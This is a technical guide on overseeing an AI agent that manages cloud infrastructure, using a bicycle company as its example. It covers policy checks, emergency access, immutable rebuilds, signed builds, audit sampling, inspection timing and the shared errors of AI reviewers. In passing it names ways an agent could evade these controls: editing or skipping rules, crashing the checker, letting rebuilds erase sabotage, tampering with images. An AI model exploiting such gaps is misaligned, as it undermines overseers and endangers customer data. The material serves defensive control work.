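| When the change is applied | Kubernetes admission control | All changes to the cluster, from files or commands | Everything outside the cluster |
| Across the account | AWS service control policies | Requests by every identity in the account | Conditions that depend on several settings together |

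The early check uses few resources and gives the agent an answer before anything changes. But some values, such as those the provider assigns later, don't exist yet when Terraform makes its plan, so a rule may have nothing to check. If a value is missing, the company should refuse the plan or ask a person.

Kubernetes admission control checks each request to create, change or delete something in a cluster (a group of machines that Kubernetes manages) before the request takes effect. An agent can't avoid the check by typing a command instead of editing a file. Companies can write the rules for these checks in OPA's language too, as Tessl notes. Admission control doesn't recheck what is already running, so a new rule has no effect on an old weak setting until someone changes that setting. The company must also decide whether Kubernetes should accept or reject changes while the rule checker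 is down. Accepting them lets repairs continue, but anyone who can crash the checker can then get around it.

A service control policy (SCP) in Amazon Web Services (AWS) sets the maximum permissions that identities in an account can have. AWS explains that it never grants permissions itself. The limit applies to administrator roles and even to the root user, the owner's login that otherwise has full power over the account. AWS recommends SCPs for rules that seldom change. The bicycle company could use one to prevent its agent from shortening log retention or turning off the audit log.

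SCPs don't apply to the management account, from which a company controls its other accounts, so the agent must have no access to that account. They also don't restrict people outside the organization. If the agent made the folder of customer records public, an SCP against reading those records wouldn't stop a stranger, so the company would have to forbid the action that makes a folder public. Because each request is checked against an SCP separately, an SCP generally can't limit the total number of addresses that several firewall rules admit, and the company needs one of the other checks for that.

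### Caps on totals and exceptions that expire

Several settings that each stay within their limits can still add up to a weak system, especially if the company grants many exceptions. It can write rules for the exceptions as well:

```
Refuse a new exception if
    three exceptions are already open, or
    it would last more than 14 days, or
    the same setting would be under exception for more than
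        30 days in a year.
```

The last condition prevents endless renewal, so an exception can't outlive its expiry date as Microsoft's storage token did.

To apply such a cap, the program needs the proposed change and a list of open exceptions, which OPA can use as outside data. Simultaneous requests can still exceed the cap. Suppose two exceptions are open, and two agents each request another at the same moment. Both checks count two, both requests pass, and the company ends up with four. It can avoid this by handling requests one at a time or counting again just before it applies each one.

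The same method works for other totals, such as the number of programs that can read customer records.

Rules can depend on the date. HashiCorp's *Defining OPA Policies* gives the example of a ban on new deployments on Fridays. But a rule that runs only when someone proposes a change won't detect an exception that expires between proposals. If the patch job's exception ends on day 12 and nobody proposes a change until day 15, the job stays off for three more days. The company should therefore also run its rules on the live system every day, or set a timer that resumes the job.

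A cloud provider can enforce expiry dates on permissions itself. *Model Checking Access Control Policies* (Gouglidis, Kagia and Hu, 2023) describes how Google's cloud lets administrators attach a date or time condition to a role. The access then ends on time even if everyone has forgotten about it.

### Proofs about several policies at once

Whether an invariant such as "only the report program can read the sales folder" holds depends on the program's permissions, the folder's own access policy and any account-wide limits. Amazon's Zelkova analyzes one policy at a time. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) presents IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, a tool that analyzes multiple policies together.

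They show why this is necessary with a role named Ace, which belongs to account 111 and wants to read a folder of photos in account 222:

| Folder's policy | Ace's policy | Amazon's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Allows account 111 | None | Refused |
| None | Allows Ace to read the photos | Refused |
| Allows account 111 | Allows Ace to read the photos | Allowed |

In the third case, Ace can open the folder because the folder's owner has trusted the whole account, and the account's administrator has passed that access on to Ace. But the folder's policy names only the account, so a tool that checks that policy alone finds no permission for Ace. If the tool requires both policies to allow Ace, it will wrongly predict a refusal. This mistake is dangerous because the company would believe that nobody else could open the folder.

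IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer queries Zelkova twice about the folder's policy, once for Ace and once for the account. It then combines the results in the same order as the engine that makes Amazon's real access decisions. Barnett and colleagues compared the tool with that engine on about 1,500 combinations of policies, and the results matched every time. The tests also revealed two special cases missing from Amazon's public documentation.

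Amazon's teams send the tool about two million requests a week, and it answers half of them within 182 milliseconds. Before changing an SCP, one team uses it to check that the new limit neither permits forbidden access nor removes permissions that applications need. The second check makes strict limits much more practical, because people often leave limits loose for fear of breaking something. In 2025 the tool was still internal, though Amazon was developing versions for customers.

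A proof of this kind covers every possible request, including those nobody thought to test. It assumes that the model matches the real engine, and the 1,500 successful tests are strong evidence of that but not proof. It also covers only permissions, so it wouldn't rule out an attacker taking over the report program through an unpatched flaw.

Data can also leak through a chain of permitted steps. In *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)*, Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati (2026) used a solver to trace which devices in a simulated smart building could pass messages to one another. Information from a first-floor door lock was supposed to stay within that floor's access system, but it could reach a light bulb on the second floor because the policy for bulbs was slightly too broad. The tool took less than 64 seconds to map the possible flows among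 devices governed by 258 real policies.

Most of this work concerns Amazon's cloud. Parisel noted in 2025 that there was little comparable work on Microsoft's Azure, so a company that uses several providers may be able to prove much less about some of its systems.

### Automated repair

A program can also try to fix a policy that breaks a rule. *CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) combines a solver with a language model to do this. The user supplies the faulty policy and a list of requests that it must allow or refuse. The solver finds the statements responsible for each wrong result, the model writes a new version of the policy, and the solver checks it. The process repeats up to five times.

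Hall and colleagues tested this on 282 faulty Amazon policies from a public help forum, using artificially generated requests. They compared it with the same language model working without the solver's report on which statements were at fault.

| Requests the policy had to handle | Fully repaired without the report | Fully repaired with the report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 84.0% |
| 20 | 52.8% | 60.3% |
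| 30 | 22.3% | 54.3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2.5% |

The collapse at 50 requests was probably due more to the model than to the method. The model was a small open one with 7 billion parameters, and current models would probably do far better.

How some repairs failed is more worrying than how many did, because the model sometimes left out an explicit ban or dropped a restriction on which network addresses could connect. The solver caught these errors because the lists included requests that the missing parts should have blocked. A user with a broken policy mostly thinks of requests that should work, and a policy that allows everything satisfies all of those. The company should therefore compare any repair with its approved baseline and check what the repair newly allows.

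### How rules fail

A program enforces only the properties that somebody wrote down. If the bicycle company's agent copied the customer records to a new server and opened that server to the internet, none of the four conditions in the company's rule would apply. Broader rules help, such as one that covers every place customer records are stored. The company could also refuse any kind of change that no rule mentions, but then it would have to write a rule for each new kind of legitimate work.

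A faulty rule may never flag anything, which looks the same as a system with no violations. The example rule in Open Policy Agent's guide is meant to block automatic approval of any Terraform plan that changes permissions. It matches only resources whose type is exactly "aws_iam", so it would miss Terraform's permission types, which have longer names such as "aws_iam_role". Before relying on a rule, a company should test it on a change that the rule is supposed to block.

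Rules also lag behind newly published flaws. Pathak (2026), in *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management*, estimates that security vendors take hours to days to deliver a simple rule, such as one that checks for a certain software version. A rule that also depends on how the software is configured typically takes several business days, because a person has to write it. Both figures are estimates of common practice, not measurements.

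Pathak proposes generating such rules automatically by matching public catalogues of flaws with a company's own list of systems. Companies would no longer have to wait for a vendor to write the rules, but they would still have to wait for the catalogues to be updated. Of 9,271 flaws published in the summer of 2024, 18.3% lacked the structured data that the method needs. The method also can't generate a rule for a risk that no catalogue lists, and public catalogues never include a company's own decisions about who may read its sales reports.

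New cloud services cause a similar delay. A ban that lists forbidden actions by name won't cover an action the provider adds next month. A list of permitted actions is safer because it leaves the new action out, but someone has to keep the list up to date.

### Broad permissions that are legitimate

Some software needs settings that a general rule would forbid. *JAF* (Garg, Cheezum and colleagues, 2026) studied 315 cloud assets, such as servers and containers, on which scanners had reported between 1 and 54 problems each, to work out which programs needed which of the reported settings. A storage system, for instance, may need broad access to the disks of the machines that hold its data, but not to those of a gateway machine where administrators only run its control program. A rule against such access would therefore raise a false alarm on the storage machines but correctly flag the gateway.

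Garg and colleagues at the security company Averlon write that often well below 0.1% of scanner findings can be exploited or have any real effect. If that is typical, a company that blocked every flagged change would mostly block harmless ones.

In the experiment, one language model analyzed each asset and another copy reviewed the analysis. When the reviewer could also see the analyses of eight other assets, the final answers were more consistent and more often acceptable. However, the same model produced, reviewed and graded the answers, and no human experts checked them. The method may be useful for drafting exceptions, but there is little evidence yet that a company could trust it to grant them.

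Other false alarms come from the way people give permission. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) tested fixed rules on agents doing simulated tasks and found 22 runs with false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had approved a recipient in an ordinary sentence, but that recipient wasn't on the rule's approved list. A company can avoid many such alarms by recording each approval in a form its rules can read, with separate fields for the setting, reason, approver and expiry date.

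### Who controls the rules

Rules can't constrain an agent that can edit them. OPA can load its rules from a remote server, so the company can keep them with its baseline, where the agent can't change them. The company must also protect the part of its deployment system that runs the check, since an agent could otherwise skip it.

A rule can lose its effect without any change to its text. Scalr's *Enforcing Policy as Code in Terraform* points out that the same rule behaves very differently depending on its enforcement level. When a change violates a rule, an advisory rule only prints a warning, a soft-mandatory rule blocks the change unless an authorized person overrides it, and a hard-mandatory rule always blocks it. Switching a rule from hard-mandatory to advisory effectively turns it off, so the company's baseline should include enforcement levels.

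A company with no security staff may have nobody suitable to take charge of the rules. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* describes a new service in which Amazon manages the account-wide limits and the customer's project owners can't undo Amazon's defaults. The service is so far open to a limited number of customers. It would suit the bicycle company well, though Amazon's defaults won't include a rule about the company's sales reports.

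### Emergency access

Engineers often object that strict rules get in the way of urgent repairs, and some evidence supports this. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compared two ways of checking an agent's actions, a gate that applied a set of policies and a language model that judged the actions directly. Both stopped every simulated attack. The agent completed 51 of 64 normal tasks with the gate and 57 with the model. During those tasks, the gate refused 25 actions and the model refused three, although some of the refusals may have been correct.

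When a rule blocks an urgent repair, the usual solution is emergency access, which engineers call "breaking glass". Suppose a bicycle company's website fails at 3 a.m. during a sale, and the only quick repair breaks a rule. The agent asks for emergency access, and a person on call grants it and records the reason. The agent gets credentials that stop working after an hour. A second person receives an alert, and every action goes into a log that the agent can't change. The next working day, someone reviews what the agent did.

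Some rules should hold even during an emergency. Few repairs require turning off the audit log or editing the security rules, so the company can keep both actions banned.

When the credentials expire, the changes made with them remain. Garg and colleagues mention that some of the problems scanners find come from shortcuts that nobody fully reversed after past incidents. The company should therefore record each emergency change that breaks a rule as an exception with its own expiry date. Those exceptions should count towards the cap, but the cap shouldn't block a repair during an outage.

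The company should also count the uses of emergency access each month. If the number rises from one to ten, either the rules are too strict for ordinary work or the agent has started to treat ordinary work as an emergency.

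## Rebuilding systems from a trusted source

Emergency repairs often leave weak settings behind because nobody remembers to reverse them. A company can remove many of these settings, without knowing what they are, by replacing the whole server with a fresh copy. With immutable infrastructure, a company never modifies a running system. Instead, it replaces the system whenever something has to change.

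### How replacement works

Each server starts from an image, a file that contains an operating system, programs and settings. Suppose the bicycle company's website needs a newer version of its payment software. The agent edits the files that describe the image, and a person reviews the edit. A program then builds a new image and tests it. If the tests pass, the company starts new servers from the image, sends visitors to them and deletes the old ones.

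Chad Fowler's *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code* (2013) describes the kind of server that rebuilding from a trusted source is meant to prevent. People make emergency edits without recording them and add scheduled jobs that no one else knows about, until everyone is afraid to touch the machine. O'Reilly's *An introduction to immutable infrastructure* credits Fowler with coining the term in its title.

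Regular rebuilding is slightly older. *Phoenix Server* (2012), on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, recommends destroying and recreating servers at regular intervals. Tools that repeatedly reapply a configuration to a running server may, like a drift scan, miss a login account that no configuration file mentions. A newly built server won't have that account.

*Immutable Server* (2013) advises against running those tools on a live server because they can introduce untested changes. A developer quoted in *The Making of Cloud Applications* (2014) had stopped putting remote login keys on servers so that staff couldn't log in and change the servers. An agent with an administrator's role may have other ways to run commands on a server, and the company would have to block those too.

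### Recovery without detection

Security researchers had already proposed regular rebuilding as a defence against undetected intruders. Arun Sood and colleagues at George Mason University developed Self-Cleansing Intrusion Tolerance (SCIT), in which some servers work while others reload a clean image. The servers swap roles on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a break-in.

Huang, Arsenault and Sood (2006) built a prototype for name servers, which translate website names into network addresses. It completed each cycle within minutes. In *Securing web servers using self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT)*, Bangalore and Sood (2009) reported cutting a web server's continuous exposure from months to less than a minute, with little slowdown.

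Nagarajan and Sood, in *SCIT Based Moving Target Defense Reduces and Shifts Attack Surface*, measured how a server changes when nobody rebuilds it. They counted the features an attacker might use, such as running programs and open ports. The count was 1,537 on a fresh web server, 1,565 after four hours of use and about 1,700 after 32 days. A scanner also found 6 new security issues after four hours and 68 after 32 days. Many of these were files or folders that too many users could modify.

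The growth in the total count is weak evidence of danger. About half of the increase over 32 days came from windows on the screen, and the count weights a window the same as an open port. The test used one computer running a home version of Windows. Sood was also affiliated with a company, SCIT Labs. The security issues are more relevant, but the study doesn't show how quickly they would appear on a modern cloud server.

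Rebuilding is harder when a service has to keep its data. In 2000, Castro and Liskov, in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, presented a design for this. In their tests, four servers each held a full copy of a file service. A user's computer accepted an answer only when two servers agreed on it, so one corrupt server couldn't deceive anyone. Each server recovered in turn:

1. A timer that an attacker can't reset interrupts the server.
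2. The server saves its data and restarts from write-protected programs.
3. It changes its keys, so that anyone who stole the old ones can't impersonate it.
4. It checks its data against the other copies and replaces whatever is damaged or out of date.

An attacker could defeat the system only by corrupting two of the four servers within a short period, which Castro and Liskov call the window of vulnerability.

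| Size of file system | Restart time | Longest recovery | Window of vulnerability | Slowdown from recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 MB | 1 second | 13 seconds | 1.5 minutes | 27% |
| 205 MB | 30 seconds | 43 seconds | 4 minutes | 16% |
| 1 GB | 30 seconds | 144 seconds | 10.5 minutes | 2% |

Castro and Liskov simulated the restarts and the protective hardware, so the times are estimates. They warn that extra copies help little if the servers tend to fail together, and they suggest having different people administer each server. An untrusted agent that administered all four could corrupt them within a few minutes.

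### The arithmetic of rebuilding

Suppose an agent makes 0.2 weakening changes a day, or six a month, which is half again as many as the bicycle company's agent made in June. If nobody reversed any of them, 73 would be in place after a year. If rebuilding removes every weakening change, r is the number of changes per day and T is the number of days between rebuilds, then:

```
Weak settings just before a rebuild = r × T
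Weak settings on average            = r × T / 2

30-day rebuild:  0.2 × 30 = 6      average 3
Daily rebuild:   0.2 × 1  = 0.2    average 0.1
```

These numbers don't depend on anyone noticing the changes, which is the main advantage over drift scans and reviews.

If a tenth of the changes survive rebuilding, the surviving changes accumulate at 0.02 a day, reaching about seven after a year however often the company rebuilds. The company also has some changes that the next rebuild will remove, on average 2.7 with monthly rebuilds and 0.09 with daily ones. At the end of the year, it has about 10 weak settings in total if it rebuilds monthly and 7.4 if it rebuilds daily.

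If the company still rebuilt monthly but cut the share that survives each rebuild from a tenth to a twentieth, it would end the year with about 6.5. After the first few months, the company would gain more from finding out what survives than from rebuilding more often.

The share of changes that survive may also rise when rebuilds become more frequent. As with automatic reversal of drift, an agent whose fixes keep disappearing may put them into the source files, so that every new image includes them. If the agent keeps turning off a security program because it blocks a backup, someone has to solve the underlying problem, ideally by giving the backup the one permission it needs.

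Even daily rebuilding can be too slow to stop an attacker. It leaves a weak setting in place for twelve hours on average, and in Orca's test attackers used the keys in public storage folders within eight hours. A rebuild removes an intruder's programs from the server, but if the new image has the same flaw, the intruder can break in again immediately.

### What survives a rebuild

| What survives | Why a new server doesn't fix it | What the company has to do |
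|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The cloud provider stores them outside the server | Restore them from approved files |
| Network rules outside the machine | The provider's firewall stays the same when the server behind it changes | Rebuild the network as well |
| Stored data | The new server uses the old disk or database | Check the database's own accounts and settings |
| Credentials | A stolen password or key still works | Issue new ones and cancel the old ones |
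| The image | Every new server starts with its weaknesses | Build a new image with current patches |
| The source files | Every new image includes the weak settings written there | Compare the files with an older approved baseline |

The assumption that only a tenth of changes survive is far too optimistic for the bicycle company. The wide firewall range, the report program's permission and the shorter log retention are settings in its cloud account, so they would survive even if the company replaced every server nightly. The paused patch job would matter less if each new image included the latest patches. But if the company kept using an image from May, each rebuild would bring back every flaw discovered since then. If three quarters of changes survived, an agent that made 0.2 changes a day would leave about 55 in place after a year.

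The company can do better by rebuilding more than its servers. Thoughtworks' *Phoenix Environments* recommends regularly recreating a whole environment, including network configuration and firewall ports. That would restore the bicycle company's original firewall range if the files still contained it. To restore permissions and log retention, the files would have to describe those too. Anything the agent had created outside the files could remain in the account, so the cleanest rebuild starts in an empty account and moves over only the data and services the company needs.

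### Protecting the image and its source

Frequent rebuilding gives an untrusted agent more reason to tamper with the image, since a single altered image can weaken every server built from it. The company has to know that the image came from the files its staff reviewed.

Reproducible builds make this possible. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical copy. The result can be a program or a whole filesystem image. The company builds the image on two separate machines and compares their hashes, short codes that almost certainly differ if the files differ. If an agent has altered one of the machines or its output, the hashes won't match.

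Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons, such as a timestamp in a file or the order of files in a folder. Developers have shown that they can remove most of these differences. *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) reports that Andrew Ayer independently verified more than 2,672 builds of the Go programming language's tools, and every one matched. In May 2026, Debian, a free operating system, began blocking new packages from its testing version if nobody could reproduce them (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Gevers later added that there would be exceptions. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that over 98% of builds were successfully reproduced.

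A company's own images may be harder to reproduce than a Debian package. If the build downloads the newest version of each program, Tuesday's image may differ from Monday's even if nobody has edited the build files. The files therefore have to name exact versions, a step that agents often omitted in the pull requests Sakib and colleagues studied. Someone also has to keep those versions up to date, or the company will keep reproducing old flaws.

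*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes a reproducible build from a verifiable one. A build is verifiable only if an outsider who has just the finished image can find out which source and build environment produced it. The company should therefore store that information with each image.

A matching hash is also weaker evidence when the builders are not independent. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) notes that if every builder uses the same compromised compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable program), they can all produce the same malicious result. The check also requires someone to do a second build, and *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) reports that much software is already reproducible but very few independent verifiers exist.

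Signed build records offer a different kind of protection. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for recording how someone built a piece of software and from which source. SLSA has three levels for builds:

- **Level 1:** A record exists, which helps to catch mistakes but is easy to forge.
- **Level 2:** A hosted build service creates and signs the record.
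- **Level 3:** The service also keeps its signing key out of reach of the build steps, so an agent that controls those steps can't easily forge a record.

The company's deployment system can check an image's signature before starting a server and refuse any image that didn't come from the approved files and build steps. This check would reject an image that the agent had built from its own edited copy. SLSA requires records of how an image was built because access settings alone are "almost impossible to get right and keep right", and they weaken gradually just as firewalls and permissions do.

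Neither method checks whether the source is safe. If the agent proposes a weak setting and an engineer approves it, two independent builders will produce identical weak images, and the signed record will be accurate. Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification, released in November 2025, added rules for reviewing and managing source code (SLSA, 2025). It recommends that two people review every change, including those made by automated accounts. But SLSA doesn't currently address reviewers who approve changes without reading them, or who approve a harmful change because it looks harmless.

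### Databases and outages

The bicycle company can delete a web server without losing anything it needs, but its database server holds the only current copy of its orders. *Immutable Server* suggests keeping such data on a separate disk that a new server can attach, or paying a provider to run the database. The company can then replace the server without losing the data. But a database usually stores user accounts and permissions with its data, so an account the agent added would reappear on the new server.

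Checking the data takes time. In Castro and Liskov's tests, a file system five times as large took eleven times as long to check and update. They suggest keeping a write-protected copy and refreshing it daily, so that a server only has to check what has changed since the last refresh.

Routine replacement also requires a program with permission to delete servers. The company should make sure this program, unlike the token in the PocketOS incident, can't delete the disks or backups.

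A faulty image can take down every server at once. The company can reduce this risk by replacing one server first, watching it for an hour, and keeping the previous image in case the new one fails. It should delete older images after a few weeks, because an agent that can choose which image to use could otherwise return to one with known flaws.

In an emergency, building and testing an image takes longer than editing a file on the server. This is probably one reason immutable infrastructure is far from universal. Figures on how many companies use it are scarce, but Yang and colleagues heard in 2025 interviews that engineers still bypass the declared files when they need a quick fix. A reasonable compromise is to allow the edit but replace the server soon afterwards. In InfoQ's *virtual panel immutable infrastructure*, Chad Fowler describes a similar rule, under which a server someone has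 changed is marked for disposal.

### Saving the evidence first

Deleting a server also deletes the evidence on it. The InfoQ interviewer asked whether engineers would stop looking for the cause of a fault once they could throw the server away. The risk is greater when the cause may be sabotage. If the bicycle company rebuilt its servers every night, an agent could weaken one in the morning, and that night's rebuild would erase any trace of the change from the server.

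The company should therefore preserve a suspicious server before deleting it:

1. Start a replacement and send visitors there, so that the investigation doesn't prolong an outage.
2. Disconnect the old server from the network but leave it running, because shutting it down erases its memory.
3. Copy the memory if possible, then the disk.
4. Store the copies, their hashes and the image's build record in a separate account that the agent can't use.

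Saving a full copy of every server every night would be expensive, and the copies would contain passwords and customer data. For routine rebuilds, the company could compare each old disk with the image it came from and keep a full copy only if it finds something unexpected. Logs and temporary files will always differ, but on a server that nobody is supposed to edit, a new login account or an altered program stands out. Like the drift scans, the comparison should run from the separate account.

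Companies can also rebuild the agent's own workspace, the machine on which it runs commands and keeps its files. Researchers already do this in tests. Gao and colleagues, for example, rebuilt the whole system before each attempt. In daily operations, a company could give the agent a fresh workspace and temporary credentials for each task, then delete both. A password left in a script would disappear with the workspace, and the agent couldn't reuse a token it had found during an earlier task. However, any firewall rules and permissions it had changed in the live system would stay changed. Before deleting the workspace, the company should save the agent's commands and their output, which may be the only record of the problem the agent was trying to solve.

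## Periodic review by an independent party

Rebuilding from the approved files removes weak settings that nobody has noticed, but it reproduces any weakness in the files themselves. Someone has to check the files for weaknesses, preferably not the agent or the people who approved its changes.

A reviewer can reread a sample of the changes made since the last review. Alternatively, the reviewer can ignore the history and examine the system as it is today. These methods find different problems:

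| Weakness | Sample of past changes | Fresh examination |
|---|---|---|
| A setting that was wrong before the agent arrived | Misses it | Can find it |
| A software flaw published since the last review | Misses it | Can find it |
| A patch job that nobody resumed | Shows the pause, if the sample includes it | Shows that the job is off |
| A change that the log didn't record | Misses it | Can find its effect |
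| A firewall opened for an hour, then closed | Can find it | Misses it |

A fresh examination can also reveal gaps in the records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week review of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. The reviewer, from the evaluation organization METR, found that some of the agents' activity wasn't monitored, which no sample of the monitored activity could have shown.

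### Sampling past changes

Suppose an agent makes 400 changes between two reviews, eight of them harmful, and the reviewer picks 40 at random. The sample leaves out 360 changes, so the chance that it leaves out the first harmful one is 360/400. If it does, the chance that it also leaves out the second is 359/399, and so on:

```
P(sample misses all 8) = 360/400 × 359/399 × ... × 353/393 = 43%
P(sample includes at least one) = 57%
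```

A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ, where v is the share of harmful changes and n is the sample size, gives 55%. The US meat inspection service (FSIS) uses it in *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020). The result is slightly low here because the formula allows for picking the same change twice, which a reviewer won't do.

Both calculations assume that the reviewer recognizes every harmful change in the sample. PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, a guide to finding contamination in buildings, states this assumption. The assumption is much more likely to hold for a laboratory test than for someone reading firewall rules. If the reviewer recognizes only half of the harmful changes, the chance of finding at least one falls from 57% to 34%.

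Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, give a formula for the sample size needed to audit an election. If n is the number of items, b the number of bad ones and c the desired chance of finding at least one, the sample size is:

(n − (b − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/b)), rounded up

For a 95% chance, this gives:

| Changes | Harmful changes | Sample needed | Share of all changes |
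|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 31 | 52% |
| 400 | 8 | 124 | 31% |
| 4,000 | 80 | 146 | 4% |

Reviewing a fixed 10% of changes would therefore be too little for the bicycle company and more than necessary for a company with 4,000 changes. Aslam and colleagues make the same objection to laws that require election officials to audit a fixed share of precincts.

The reviewer is more likely to find a harmful change by sampling more heavily from the risky ones. Suppose 100 of the 400 changes affect firewalls, permissions, patches or logs, and these include seven of the eight harmful changes. If the reviewer takes 30 changes from this group and 10 from the other 300, the chance of including a harmful one rises from 57% to 93%. But if the reviewer has misjudged the risk and all eight are in the group of 300, the chance is only 24%. A company should therefore always sample some changes that look harmless,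 and occasionally check whether its risk categories are still accurate.

A reviewer can also pick suspicious changes by hand. *AS 2315*, a US audit standard from the PCAOB, accepts samples chosen by judgement as well as statistical ones. The reviewer may find more problems by using judgement, but can't then calculate how likely the sample was to miss something.

If a reviewer checks 40 of the 400 changes at random and finds none harmful, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 28 of the 400 are harmful. There could still easily be eight, since such a sample would miss all eight 43% of the time.

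A reviewer who finds a harmful change should correct it and look for others. A random sample of 40 contains 0.8 of the eight harmful changes on average, so a company that corrected only those it found in the sample would leave more than seven in place on average. If one change in the 40 is harmful, a rough estimate is that nine of the other 360 are too, although this is very uncertain. The reviewer should first check the rest of the same task, since insecure steps tend to cluster, and then check similar changes, changes by the same account, and the current settings.

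### When to review

Game theorists have studied the timing of inspections since the 1960s, starting with arms control (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*). In their models, an inspector tries to catch a violation early and the other party tries to delay discovery. These models are useful even if an agent is probably honest, because a company can use them to estimate how long a change that weakens security could last if it came at a bad time.

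Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, analyze a period that ends with a thorough inspection and allows one extra inspection before it. Suppose the period is a 91-day quarter. If the company always holds the extra review in the middle, a change made just after a review lasts about 45 days, until the next one. No other fixed date is better, because moving the review lengthens one of the two gaps.

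The company can lower that figure by choosing the review date at random. If the quarter runs from 0 to 1, the best plan draws the review time s with probability density 1/(1 − s), from the start of the quarter up to s = 1 − 1/e, or about day 58. The density rises because a change made just after a late review has less time left before the final inspection. After day 58, the final inspection is close enough that an extra review isn't worth holding. Whatever date a change is made, it lasts at most 1/e of the quarter on average, or about 33 days.

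This assumes that reviews never miss a problem. If they miss 20% of problems and raise no false alarms, the average rises to about 41 days under Rothenstein and Zamir's formula.

Random review dates leave honest mistakes in place longer. An honest mistake is about equally likely on any day, so it lasts 23 days on average with a review in the middle of the quarter and 27 with a random date. The company accepts those extra four days or so because the random plan shortens the worst case by 12 days.

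Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, find a similar trade-off in a model of firms that care about their reputation. Scheduled reviews are best when the inspector mainly wants to learn about quality, and random ones are best when the inspector mainly wants to encourage effort. When both matter, the best policy is to leave a firm alone for a fixed time after an inspection, then inspect some firms on schedule and the others at random. Ball and Knoepfle, in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, conclude that random inspections are best for work that mainly prevents breakdowns, a description that fits security well. Both models assume that the inspected party responds to incentives, which an AI agent may not do.

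A company could schedule reviews at random, much like the inspection plan in *Statistical Constraints* (2014), in which past inspections don't help predict the next one. Each morning, a program outside the agent's control would order a review with a probability of 1 in 90. The expected wait is then always 90 days, even if the last review was yesterday. But about 13% of waits would exceed 180 days, so the company should also set a maximum wait.

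### What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer is independent of an agent if the two answer to different people, rely on different evidence and tend to make different mistakes. An outside firm may answer to different people but still rely on the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, for instance if it works only from the agent's reports and uses the same model to read them.

Separation of duties is the traditional way to divide authority. In accounting, the clerk who approves an invoice doesn't also issue the payment, so a false payment requires two people to make a mistake or act dishonestly. For security settings, the agent can propose a change, a person can approve it, and someone else can review the result later. This separation fails if the agent can use the approver's account. It is weaker if everyone involved reports to one manager whose main concern is keeping the website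 up.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that reviewers keep control of their reports, disclose conflicts of interest and accept no payment that depends on the findings. Companies can also rotate reviewers, and bar them for a time from taking a job with a company they have reviewed. The drawback of rotation is that each new reviewer has to learn the system again.

The reviewer can check the live settings and the protected copy of the audit log as separate evidence before reading the agent's explanation.

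Separate errors are harder to arrange. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of problems. If p is that share and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

```
both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

ρ = 0:    0.04 + 0             =  4%
ρ = 0.5:  0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16    = 12%
ρ = 1:    0.04 + 0.16          = 20%
```

If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer catches only 40% of what the first one missed, compared with 80% if their errors were independent.

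### An AI reviewer built on the agent's model

A second copy of the agent's model is the cheapest reviewer, and it catches some mistakes. In an experiment in *Broken by Default* (2026), several models reviewed their own code, which a solver had proved vulnerable. They recognized the vulnerability in 70 of 89 pieces and missed it in the other 19 (21%). The models evidently had the knowledge to identify many of the weaknesses they had created.

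But models can be too lenient with their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that GPT-5 rated its own incorrect code more favourably than Claude Sonnet 4 did. Letting models reason more didn't remove the bias.

Song (*When Does a Second Model Help?*, 2026) tested whether a different model makes a better second reviewer. The test used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model found 64 of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85.

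The mixed pair still missed 65 errors, whereas independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have missed about 54. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. The mixed pair's advantage may also have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, because it did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The result is encouraging but weak, partly because Song couldn't check the same-model records against the raw output and the main comparison used one of the more favourable pairs of runs.

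Larger studies confirm that different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

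*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that this similarity affects how they judge each other's answers. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. These models are old now, but the trend suggests that shared errors may be more common among current ones. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the average correlation between the errors of three companies' models at 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

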